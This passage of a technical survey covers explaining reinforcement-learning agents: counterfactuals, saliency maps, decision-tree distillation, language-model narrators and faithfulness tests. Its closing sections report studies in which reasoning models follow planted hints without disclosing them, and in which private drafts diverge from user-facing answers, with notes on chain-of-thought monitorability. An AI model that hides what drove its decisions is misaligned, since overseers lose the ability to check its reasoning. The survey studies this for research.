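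Roy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, which apply to any agent that talks. An agent's words have *correlational* faithfulness if its behaviour matches them, and *causal* faithfulness if changing the words changes the behaviour to match. The agents with ordinary decoders did about as well as the self-talk agents on correlational faithfulness but failed on causal faithfulness.

### Writing a reason before acting

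Large models that turn images and text into actions can write a reason $e$ in ordinary sentences before acting. This is the explanation-first order, $\pi(e \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, e)$. But the part that produces the action also receives the state $s$, so the formula allows it to ignore $e$. A concept-based policy, by contrast, has to choose its action through its concepts.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies this to driving. The model writes a short account of what it is about to do and why, then generates a path for the car. For example, it might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is stepping into the road. People and automatic tools produced the training examples, which tie each reason to a particular driving decision. After learning from these examples, the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning and agreement between the reason and the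 path.

In difficult situations, the system planned up to 12% more accurately than a comparable model that produced only paths. The extra round of training improved the agreement between reason and action by 37% compared with the same model before that round, but we can't tell from this figure alone how often the two still disagree. In road tests, the system responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres.

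Agreement between the stated reason and the action is only a correlational measure of faithfulness. The model may choose to brake from the image alone and then write a reason that fits, and rewarding agreement encourages this as much as it encourages acting on the reason. An engineer could tell the two apart by keeping the image the same, changing the text from "the short corridor is dry" to "the short corridor is flooded", and checking whether the robot still drives in.

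In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), a model controlling a robot arm learned to write down its plan, its current subtask and the positions of relevant objects before each movement. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose by 28 percentage points, and people could correct its behaviour by changing the reasoning in plain language, so the written reasoning evidently had some influence on its actions. Generating this text before each movement also made the robot slower.

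*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) then examined why the reasoning helped. Part of the benefit came from learning to produce the reasons, which improved the model's internal representation of the scene. Models that trained on reasons but didn't write them out while working clearly outperformed models trained without reasons, and they ran about three times as fast as models that did write them out. A robot that improves after learning to explain itself may therefore owe much of the improvement to the training, whether or not the reasons it writes have anything to do with its actions.

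## After the action: reconstructing why it was chosen

Most trained agents have no parts that a person can interpret, and nobody records what they predicted when they acted. When a supervisor asks in the evening why the delivery robot took the short corridor that morning, they have the trained policy, a log of the trip and perhaps a world model to work with. Anyone who can run the policy can still test it in other situations.

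### What would have had to be different?

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, define the closest counterfactual, the most similar situation in which the policy would have acted otherwise, as

$$s^{*} \in \arg\min_{s'\,:\,\pi(s') \neq \pi(s_0)} d(s', s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the real state and $d$ is the distance between two states. For numerical variables, such as a position, $d$ adds up the differences. For categories, such as the colour of a door, it adds 1 for each one that differs.

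If we change only $p$, the robot's predicted chance of slipping, the closest counterfactual lies just past the point where the two corridors are worth the same:

$$7.1 - 28.1p = 3.851 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{3.249}{28.1} \approx 0.116$$

The robot could have given this 11.6% threshold in its forecast, and after the action the threshold serves as the counterfactual explanation. It applies to the risk the robot predicts, not the true risk. If the camera can't detect clear oil on the floor, the oil could raise the true risk to 50% without changing the robot's choice.

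It helps to change something the supervisor can see, such as the wetness of the floor, rather than a probability. Suppose the robot grades wetness in whole levels from 0 to 10, and each level adds 2 percentage points to the predicted chance of slipping. This morning's floor was at level 5. At level 6 the prediction is 12%, the short corridor is worth 3.728, and the robot takes the long one. The choice would also flip if the long corridor were one step shorter, because the long corridor would then be worth 5.39. Both changes have a distance of 1. If the robot graded wetness from 0 to 100 instead, the floor would have to go from 50 to 58, and shortening the long corridor would become the only closest counterfactual. The robot behaves the same way on both scales, so the explanation depends partly on how someone chose to measure wetness.

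Elashkin and Grumberg find the closest counterfactuals with an exact search. Starting from the real state, their algorithm changes one variable by one unit and runs the policy on the result. If the action changes, the algorithm records the new state as a counterfactual; otherwise, it continues searching outwards from that state. It needs no access to the network's parameters, and it can't be wrong about the policy's action in any state it lists, because it has run the policy there.

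The search also returns the connected set of states in which the action stays the same, which Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region. They tried it on a small taxi game. When the taxi stood on the passenger's square, the trained policy's decision to pick up the passenger had a region of only three states, which differed only in the destination. This makes sense because the destination doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick someone up. In another state, the fully trained policy correctly drove south and had a region of 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly drove north, and any single change to the state altered its action. A small region can therefore indicate either precision or confusion, and the user has to know the task to tell which.

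Exact search suits deterministic policies and states made up of a few discrete variables, but not camera images, where changing a few pixels may produce specks that mean nothing to a person. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a network to generate the altered image. Game images are grouped by the action the agent takes, and the generator learns to turn an image from one group into an image that belongs in another, as other tools turn pictures of horses into zebras. A second network classifies the result by whether it looks real and which action the agent would take. The generator must also be able to translate the image back to the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

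Huber and colleagues then ran the agents on the generated images. The agents took the desired action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the only earlier method. So even with the better method, 30% to 54% of the images were wrong about what the agent would do. The test was also slightly artificial. These agents normally receive four successive frames, which show motion, but the generator makes only one. The researchers copied it four times, so the agents saw a frozen scene.

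People still learned something from the images. In a study with 81 participants, Huber and colleagues asked which objects mattered most to three *Pac-Man* agents trained with different rewards. Participants averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 with the new images, 1.18 with the earlier method's images and 0.80 with none. The images did not make them better at choosing which agent to use for a given task. A builder can improve the set of images with little extra computation by running the policy on each one and discarding those that fail.

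### Counterfactuals for a working system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* introduced EARL in 2026, a Python library that lets developers try four methods on the same agent. One is a version of Huber and colleagues' generator for states made of numbers instead of pixels. The other three are variants of RACCER, which looks for counterfactuals that the agent could reach by acting. It prefers states that are few actions away, that lie on a path the policy would plausibly follow, and that the agent would reach reliably despite chance events.

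The first variant uses a tree search. The second, RACCER-Advance, uses an evolutionary algorithm to find future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind searches past actions in the same way. For the delivery robot, it might find that if the robot had stopped to charge first, it would have reached the junction after the cleaner mopped and would have taken the long corridor. Such an explanation describes something that could have happened. But if none of the robot's actions affects how wet the floor is when it arrives, the search can't find the simplest counterfactual, a wetter floor.

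The library's developers tested it on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where an agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. They chose 100 states where the choice of action mattered a lot. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of them, but this was easy because any different action counted, even moving one bike fewer.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Share of variables changed |
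|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The generator is fast only after well over half a day of training. Its implausible states broke simple rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The last column is more worrying for people reading the explanations, because it means the generator changed about 26 of the state's 38 variables on average, and even the tree search changed about 12. "You would have moved different bikes if these 26 numbers had been different" may be true, but it doesn't identify a reason. The tests did not involve users.

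A counterfactual can also change the agent's goal, a case that *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds to the usual definition. With this morning's floor, the robot would have taken the long corridor if its designer had set the discount factor above about 0.937 instead of at 0.9. Finding this out requires either a calculation like the one for the corridors or a second policy trained with the other setting, since showing the trained policy other floors would not reveal it.

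*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for finding slightly different actions that would have led to a better result. In one test, an agent sets insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A second policy learns to improve the outcome while staying close to the original doses, and it can be made to give a fixed dose when blood sugar falls below a threshold. According to AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), the method found improvements in more than 50% to 80% of test cases. A doctor could use these alternative doses to correct the agent, but they don't explain why the agent chose the original ones.

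### A world model that runs backwards

Singh and colleagues generate counterfactual states with the agent's own world model. To the usual forward model they add a reverse world model, which estimates the state that came before:

$$Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Suppose a user asks why the robot didn't take the long corridor. The forward model predicts the state that would follow from entering it. The reverse model then uses that state and the action "long" to generate an earlier state that could have led there. The user sees an image of this earlier state, which shows how the world should have looked for the robot to take the long corridor.

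The agent is a modified DreamerV3, which learns from stored sequences of images and actions. Singh and colleagues train the reverse model on the same sequences in reverse order, without the rewards and the signals that an episode continues. They shift the actions so that each image is paired with the action that led to it. The reverse model learns to predict the previous image's code from the later image and that action, and a decoder turns the code into a picture. The forward and reverse models each have 25 million parameters and train side by side.

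It is not obvious why running forwards and then backwards should lead anywhere other than the real state. By Bayes's rule, the reverse model's estimate depends on three things:

$$Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\rho(s_t)$$

Here $\rho(s_t)$ is how often the agent was in state $s_t$ during training, and $\pi$ is a mixture of all the policies it followed while learning. The reverse model therefore favours states in which the agent often took the action, which is what a counterfactual needs, but it also favours states that were common during training.

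This can produce a false explanation. Suppose the robot met a slightly wet floor on 900 training trips and took the long corridor on 20% of them, mostly early on, while it was still experimenting. On another 100 trips the floor was very wet, and the robot always took the long corridor. If the wet patch isn't visible from inside the long corridor, the 180 trips that began with a slightly wet floor look the same in the reverse model's input as the 100 that began with a very wet one. The model would tend to generate the slightly wet floor because it is more common in the data, even though the finished policy takes the short corridor on that floor.

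The remedy is to run the policy on the generated state and check whether it takes the desired action. Singh and colleagues don't report doing this. The agents that Huber and colleagues tested often failed this check, so a builder shouldn't assume that Singh and colleagues' generated states would pass it.

The study of whether people benefit is more encouraging. Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online and showed them an agent that makes coffee in a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, someone had tampered with the agent's surroundings, and the agent failed or wasted time. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent at work, and 37 people also saw an image from the reverse model with each snapshot. All the participants then had to pick the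 right object from a list of four, and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What had happened | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
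| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who saw the generated images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

The setting favoured the method, though. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, training each one in a room where nothing moved so that it would fail when something did. The reverse model learned from the same unchanging room. Its images may therefore have worked mainly as pictures of the room before anyone changed it, and participants could find the answer by comparing them with the snapshots. A photograph of the training room might have helped as much, but the study had no group that saw one. If an agent had trained in many different rooms, there would be no single original room to compare with the snapshots.

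Singh and colleagues hope users could go on to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. Knowing that a missing object confused the agent helps, but it doesn't guarantee that putting something in its place will produce the desired action, particularly if the generated image misrepresented the policy.

### What did it attend to?

Saliency maps show how much each part of an image influenced a network's output. They are the most common way of explaining single actions in the survey by Saulières, which found only five methods that use counterfactual states. One way to make a map is to calculate how much the output would change after a tiny change to each pixel. Another is to blur or cover one patch at a time, run the network again and record how much the output changes. A third traces the output back through the network's layers and divides the credit for it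 among the inputs.

The result depends on which output the map explains. Suppose we cover the wet patch so that the robot responds as if the floor were dry. The value of the short corridor rises from 4.29 to 7.1, so a map of that value marks the patch strongly. But the robot takes the short corridor either way, so a map of the chosen action leaves the patch blank. Both maps are correct, but someone who sees only the first may conclude that the wet patch explains the robot's choice, when the robot chose the corridor in spite of it.

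Covering a patch can also create an image unlike any the robot saw in training, so the robot may respond to a grey square differently than it would to a dry floor.

Inferring a strategy from a map is subjective, as Milani and colleagues warned, and experiments that alter the highlighted objects have contradicted some plausible interpretations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that researchers typically make maps for one trained agent in only a few situations. Measuring the maps over many situations is more systematic. In one such analysis of Atari games, the agents' maps gradually came to resemble records of where human players look, and agents whose maps became more similar to these records tended to play better. Even so, an agent and a human can look at the same object for different reasons.

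### What rule does it seem to follow?

A user who has watched the robot for a month may want a rule that covers all its trips. A small decision tree trained to imitate the policy can supply one, a method called distillation. The usual measure of success is the share of new states in which the tree $\hat\pi$ chooses the same action as the policy:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\right]$$

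Papers usually call this number "fidelity", as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does, but fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness. Suppose cleaners mop the short corridor every evening after six. The robot avoids it then because the floor is wet, but a tree could predict its choices perfectly with the rule "after six, take the long corridor". The rule is readable and plausible, but it gives the wrong reason for the robot's choices, and the error will go unnoticed until someone mops at a different time, such as noon.

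High agreement can also hide errors in the cases people care about. If the robot takes the short corridor on 95% of trips, the rule "always take the short corridor" agrees with the robot 95% of the time but fails on every trip that might surprise someone. In an extreme case from *ReShap* (2026), the recorded play of one agent in each of two Atari games contained only a single action, so a rule that always predicts that action would agree with the recording perfectly.

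Agreement also doesn't show how well the tree would perform the task. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple statistical model agreed with an agent for the game *Ms. Pac-Man* 82.9% of the time but played badly. A decision tree for the game *Road Runner* agreed with its agent only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the agent did. Because it disagreed so often, that tree would be a poor explanation of the agent's policy, even though it could be a good replacement for it.

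Even a tree that succeeds at the same task may use a different strategy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) distilled a policy that balances a pole on a cart into a tree. The original policy made small, smooth adjustments, while the tree kept the pole up by switching rapidly between a few fixed levels of force. An engineer who read the tree would learn a way to balance the pole, but not how the original policy does it.

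A larger tree can improve agreement, but trees soon become too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* had about 1,800 branching points at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A computer can check a tree that large, but a person can follow only one path through it at a time.

One improvement is to measure agreement separately for each action. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract logical rules for each action from an agent's behaviour, using concepts that a person has defined. Their "activation rate" measures how well the rules for an action match what the agent does. For the delivery robot, this measure would reveal a bad rule for the long corridor even if the robot rarely went that way.

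The gap can remain even when the explaining model learns from the same experience as the policy. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains extra networks alongside an agent, one for each source of reward. Each network learns how strongly its source affects each state and action, and the system turns the results into sentences such as "going down feels safer". In a study with 81 people, 86% of those who saw these explanations correctly predicted the agent's route in both test rounds, compared with 55% of those who saw none.

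But when Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the extra networks to predict the agent's actions, the predictions matched the policy only 72% of the time, or 76% with a classifier trained for the purpose. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one source had a strong influence. The training rule is partly responsible for the mismatch. As in HRA, it trains each network as if only that network's source mattered, and even as if a penalty were something to seek out. The network for slips would therefore estimate how easily the robot could slip if it tried to, not how much its policy risks slipping.

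### Letting a language model tell the story

A path through a decision tree is a list of conditions, such as "wetness below 6" and "no trolley ahead". In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues use a language model to turn such lists into ordinary sentences. They first distil the policy into a tree. They collect states reached by the tree as well as by the policy, so that the tree also learns what the policy would do after the tree makes a mistake. For each action, they then give the language model the path through the tree, a description of the task and some worked examples.

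The tests used a simulated rescue mission in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. Some engineers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. In some states, both kinds of engineer would make the same move. In these ambiguous cases, when the engineer was exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time if it was given the path through the tree. It never did so when given only examples of the engineer's past behaviour, or nothing beyond the current situation. It assumed the engineer was on its way to clear rubble, because one would expect that on a rescue mission.

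A narrator produces a plausible story that the policy doesn't follow when it fills gaps with what a sensible agent would probably be doing. Explanations matter most when the agent is doing something else. The tree reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because its conditions don't include the agent's purpose. Given "wetness below 6, so take the short corridor", a language model might add that the robot wanted to save its battery, even though the robot's reward doesn't include battery use.

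In a study with 29 people, the explanations based on the tree raised the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move about fourfold compared with no explanation, and did about as well as explanations by a human expert. But participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. They also liked the explanations based on past behaviour about as much as those based on the tree, although the ones based on past behaviour were much worse for prediction. Some said in interviews that they had noticed an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent.

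The language models in these tests are several generations old, and newer ones may invent less. But a better language model can't fix a tree that misdescribes the policy, and it may make the mistake more convincing. The agents also followed hand-written rules, which let the researchers check the explanations against the agents' true intentions. A tree can probably copy such rules more easily than it can copy a neural network. Zhang and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the explanations match the agent's actual decision process.

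*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a coordinator, which chooses among several explanation tools to answer a user's typed question. One tool scores how much each input influenced the action. Another simulates the future and splits the expected reward by source and by time. Others simulate what would happen if the agent acted differently. A second language model describes the resulting charts in words, and three more write, check and repair any code the question requires.

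The example agent controls two pumps that keep water in a set of tanks at the right levels. A user can ask what would happen if one pump ran at a fixed voltage, if the agent behaved more "conservatively", or if a simple on-off controller replaced it. (Kim and colleagues call these counterfactuals, but they change the actions and leave the situation alone, so they answer contrastive questions.) For "conservative", the system smooths the agent's actions:

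$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(a_t^{\text{old}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, each new action moves only 30% of the way from the previous action to the one the agent would have chosen. The language model sets $\alpha$ when the user doesn't, so it also determines how cautious "conservative" behavior is.

With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in its instructions, the coordinator chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions, so the system usually answers the question the user asked. The researchers assessed whether the answers are true of the agent only by examining examples. The simulated futures come from a simulator of the tanks, so they show what would happen, not what the agent expected. An engineer can check the sentences against the charts, which Zhang and colleagues' users could not do.

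### Explaining a habit

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining, rather than any single action. Suppose the robot's policy is partly random, and the robot takes the short corridor on 30% of trips when the floor is very wet. Any one of these trips might look like an experiment or bad luck, but taking the corridor that often is a problem.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose making the pattern itself the thing to explain. They define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a larger number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly:

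$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

For the robot, we could collect a fixed set $D$ of camera images of very wet floors and average the probability that the policy takes the short corridor:

$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{o \in D} \pi(\text{short} \mid o)$$

The question "why does the robot keep driving through puddles?" then becomes "why is $m(\pi)$ as high as 0.3?" Because the images are fixed, calculating $m$ requires no new trips or simulation. $m$ also has a gradient, so a developer can work out how each of the network's parameters affects it.

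Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could use this. The first compares the direction in which each training experience pushed the network's parameters with the direction that would raise $m$. For the robot, it might point to some early trips on which it crossed a puddle without slipping. The second estimates how much each input, such as the brightness of the floor, contributes to the behaviour. The third looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring $m$ to a chosen level $m^{*}$:

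$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \left|m(\pi_\theta) - m^{*}\right| + k\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The second term measures how far the new policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the original $\pi_{\theta_0}$, and $k$ sets the term's weight. This counterfactual changes the policy and keeps the situation the same. Comparing the two policies would show in which situations the robot has to act differently to lose the habit.

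These three methods are so far only proposals. Rachum and colleagues did not build them, but they did measure how an agent's behaviour changed during training in a driving simulator. They picked six situations in which a car had turned or sped up and crashed two steps later, and averaged the probability that the policy would repeat the action. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. The researchers worked out this reason from the rewards, without needing any of the three methods.

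The value of $m$ is computed directly from the policy, so it contains no errors from imitating the policy. The explanation can still be false if the situations are poorly chosen. For example, if we measure overtaking by whether a car changes lanes 20 metres behind another, we will wrongly conclude that a car that waits until 10 metres rarely overtakes. Policies may also act senselessly in situations they never reach. If the robot always turns back before it gets to a flooded junction, testing its policy on an image of that junction will reveal a "habit" that it never shows in the building.

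## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and helps people

An engineer may have a decision tree, a few counterfactuals and a written account that each give a reason why the delivery robot took the short corridor. Some of these reasons may be false, and even a true one may not help the supervisor. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first. A computer can compare an explanation with the policy's actions in minutes. Testing it by altering the robot's surroundings takes longer, and a study with people takes longest. An explanation that fails an early test doesn't need the later ones.

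### Agreement in unseen states

The engineer should first check whether the explanation predicts what the policy does in states not used to produce the explanation. The engineer should set aside whole trips rather than single camera frames, because two successive frames are nearly identical, and a tree trained on one will score well on the other even if its rule is wrong.

Suppose the engineer runs a tree and the robot's policy on 1,000 new junctions. The tree predicts that the robot will take the long corridor whenever the floor is very wet:

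| Floor | Junctions | Robot takes short corridor | Tree predicts short corridor | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or damp | 940 | 940 | 938 | 99.8% |
| Very wet | 60 | 48 | 0 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 988 | 938 | 95% |

The tree agrees with the robot 95% of the time, but a supervisor who reads it will believe that the robot avoids very wet floors, when it drives across them four times in five. Measuring agreement separately for each action exposes some bad rules but not this one, because the tree is right about 938 of the 988 trips through the short corridor and all 12 trips through the long one. The failure appears only when someone groups the junctions by the state of the floor.

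The engineer therefore has to decide in advance which situations matter and collect enough examples of each. A random sample of 100 junctions would contain about six very wet floors, too few to measure reliably how often the tree is right about them. Even a perfect score on 60 very wet floors doesn't rule out errors, since a tree that is wrong about one in 20 would still get all 60 right about 5% of the time.

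Leaving states out of the test can also raise the measured agreement. When Zhang and colleagues measured how well their CausalXRL graphs predicted agents' actions, they tested only states for which the graph contained a cause of the action. Users would also want to know how often the graphs contain no cause.

### Changing the supposed cause

Agreement tests can miss a false cause. The rule "after six, take the long corridor" can match a robot's behavior even if the robot is actually avoiding a floor that is wet from evening mopping. Mopping the floor at noon, or setting the robot's clock to seven while the floor is dry, would expose the error. If an explanation gives the right cause, changing that cause should change the action in the direction the explanation implies, and changing something else should not.

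An engineer can test the explanation "the robot chose the short corridor because the floor was only moderately wet" by making the floor wetter. Suppose one more level of wetness should send the robot the other way. The engineer raises the wetness by one level at 100 recorded junctions, and the robot switches corridors at 30 of them. The engineer needs a comparison to interpret this result. If an equally large change to the colour of the walls makes the robot switch at 28 junctions, the policy is probably just sensitive to any change.

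A negative result also needs care, because a factor can be a good reason for an action even if removing it alone doesn't change the action. Suppose a trolley blocks the short corridor and the floor is very wet, and either would be enough to send the robot the long way. Drying the floor alone changes nothing, and neither does moving the trolley alone. The engineer has to do both to see the robot change its route.

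Researchers have often not tested their explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims had further experimental support. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

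Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind on Atari games. Covering pixels can create unnatural images, so they changed the game itself and let it draw the new picture. They also tried to change one thing at a time. With the robot, for example, moving the wet patch from the left of the corridor to the right changes only the patch's position, and it is still in the robot's way. Carrying the robot to another junction would change too many things to show which one mattered.

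In *Breakout*, players bounce a ball to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight it, so people concluded that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels. In their first test, Atrey and colleagues checked this by shifting the bricks sideways. If the highlighting reflected a general concept of a tunnel, it should have moved with the tunnel, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not properly restore it.

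In *Amidar*, a maze game, the maps strongly highlighted the displayed score. The researchers changed the score to a fixed number, a random number or a countdown from 3,000, or occasionally reset it to zero. Reward fell by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, so the score did influence its play. But the highlighting hardly changed, and across the tests, changes in reward and highlighting correlated at only 0.04 to 0.27. The researchers also found no meaningful relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its highlighting, although the nearest enemies had seemed to be highlighted most. This was true even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

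The *Amidar* result is the most damaging because the researchers compared the saliency map with what the agent did. In *Breakout*, they checked whether the map changed, but not where the agent sent the ball. Their test shows that the map isn't evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, though it might still do so. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then making each one falsifiable by specifying which objects are highlighted, what that implies the agent has learned to recognise, and how the agent will behave if the hypothesis is right.

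### Editing a plan inside the agent

To test an explanation that refers to something inside the network, such as a plan, researchers have to change the network's internal state. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no world model, but it already behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more puzzles when it had to stand still for a few steps before moving.

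Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would have to contain, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They trained probes to read these answers from the agent's memory. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the information could not simply be read off the board. Together, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved while the agent stood still, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that would not work.

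A probe could read all this from a memory that the agent never consults. To find out, the researchers wrote a different plan into the memory. A probe represents each answer $k$, such as "left" or "never", as a list of numbers $w_k$, and they added that list to the memory $g$ at the chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, much like the robot's two corridors. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers marked squares along it as "never" and pointed the first square of the long route the right way. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of numbers of similar size. Each figure below is the share of successes in 200 puzzles, averaged over five sets of probes or random lists:

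| Layer of the network | Agent's route: plan edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, so an experiment without them would have overstated the probes' contribution. The random results also varied greatly from one list to another. Even so, the plan edits worked much better than the random ones, and they changed the agent's behaviour in the specific way that the plan implied. This is stronger evidence than the test of IRIS's internal codes, which showed only that larger edits changed the predictions more.

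So an agent without a world model may still have a plan to report, and "it is going round because it means to push the left box first" can faithfully explain what it does. I'm cautious about expecting the same from a delivery robot. The Sokoban agent's memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, so it was easy to know where to look. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment learns to plan. They also had to repeat their edits at every step to keep the agent off the short route, and the plans they decoded with probes were often missing an arrow.

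### What written reasons leave out

An agent that writes a reason before acting needs a further test, because its reason may be true and still omit what determined the decision. Researchers usually test for this by planting a cue. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards another answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. A builder could test the robot in the same way by placing a sign at the junction that reads "the manager likes the short corridor".

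Models trained to reason at length do better on this test than ordinary ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Disclosure was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

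These percentages depend partly on the marking method. Young applied three automatic methods for deciding whether a text acknowledged the hint to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A builder who compares two robots should mark both robots' texts with the same method and read a sample of them.

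It also matters which text people see. These models write a long private draft and then a short answer for the user. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same dataset, reports that draft and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most open model in Young's ranking, they diverged in 92.5%. An engineer reading its drafts would learn about most of the hints, and a user reading its answers would learn about few of them. (The 10,506 cases include every answer that matched a misleading hint, so in some the model may have made the same mistake without any help.)

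A disclosure rate covers only the decisions that the cue changed, so an agent with a higher rate can still leave more influenced decisions unexplained. Suppose the sign at the junction changes 10 of one robot's 100 choices, and the robot mentions the sign in 4 of those 10. The sign changes 50 of a second robot's 100 choices, and that robot mentions it in 40 of them. The second robot's disclosure rate is 80% and the first's is 40%, but the second leaves 10 influenced choices unexplained and the first leaves 6. Real models also differ in how often a cue influences them. In the dataset behind *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, each model answered 2,988 questions with hints, and the number of answers that followed the hint ranged from 565 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 1,324 for Qwen3.5-27B.

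*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. It adds that checking for mentions can also make an unfaithful explanation look faithful, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. I think the paper is right about what "faithful" should mean. The robot might read the sign, weigh the steps and the risk of slipping again, and accurately report how that led it into the short corridor, without mentioning the sign. Its reason would be incomplete but not invented. The omission is still a problem for a supervisor who wants to know whether signs can steer the robot.

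Besides planting cues, the builder should alter or delete parts of the written reason to see whether the action changes accordingly, and rephrase the reason to check that the robot isn't relying on quirks of wording that people can't read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends publishing the results of all three kinds of test, and found that no leading AI developer reports a comprehensive set. A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee good results on the others. Researchers have trained models to disclose more, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

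### Letting a machine play the reader

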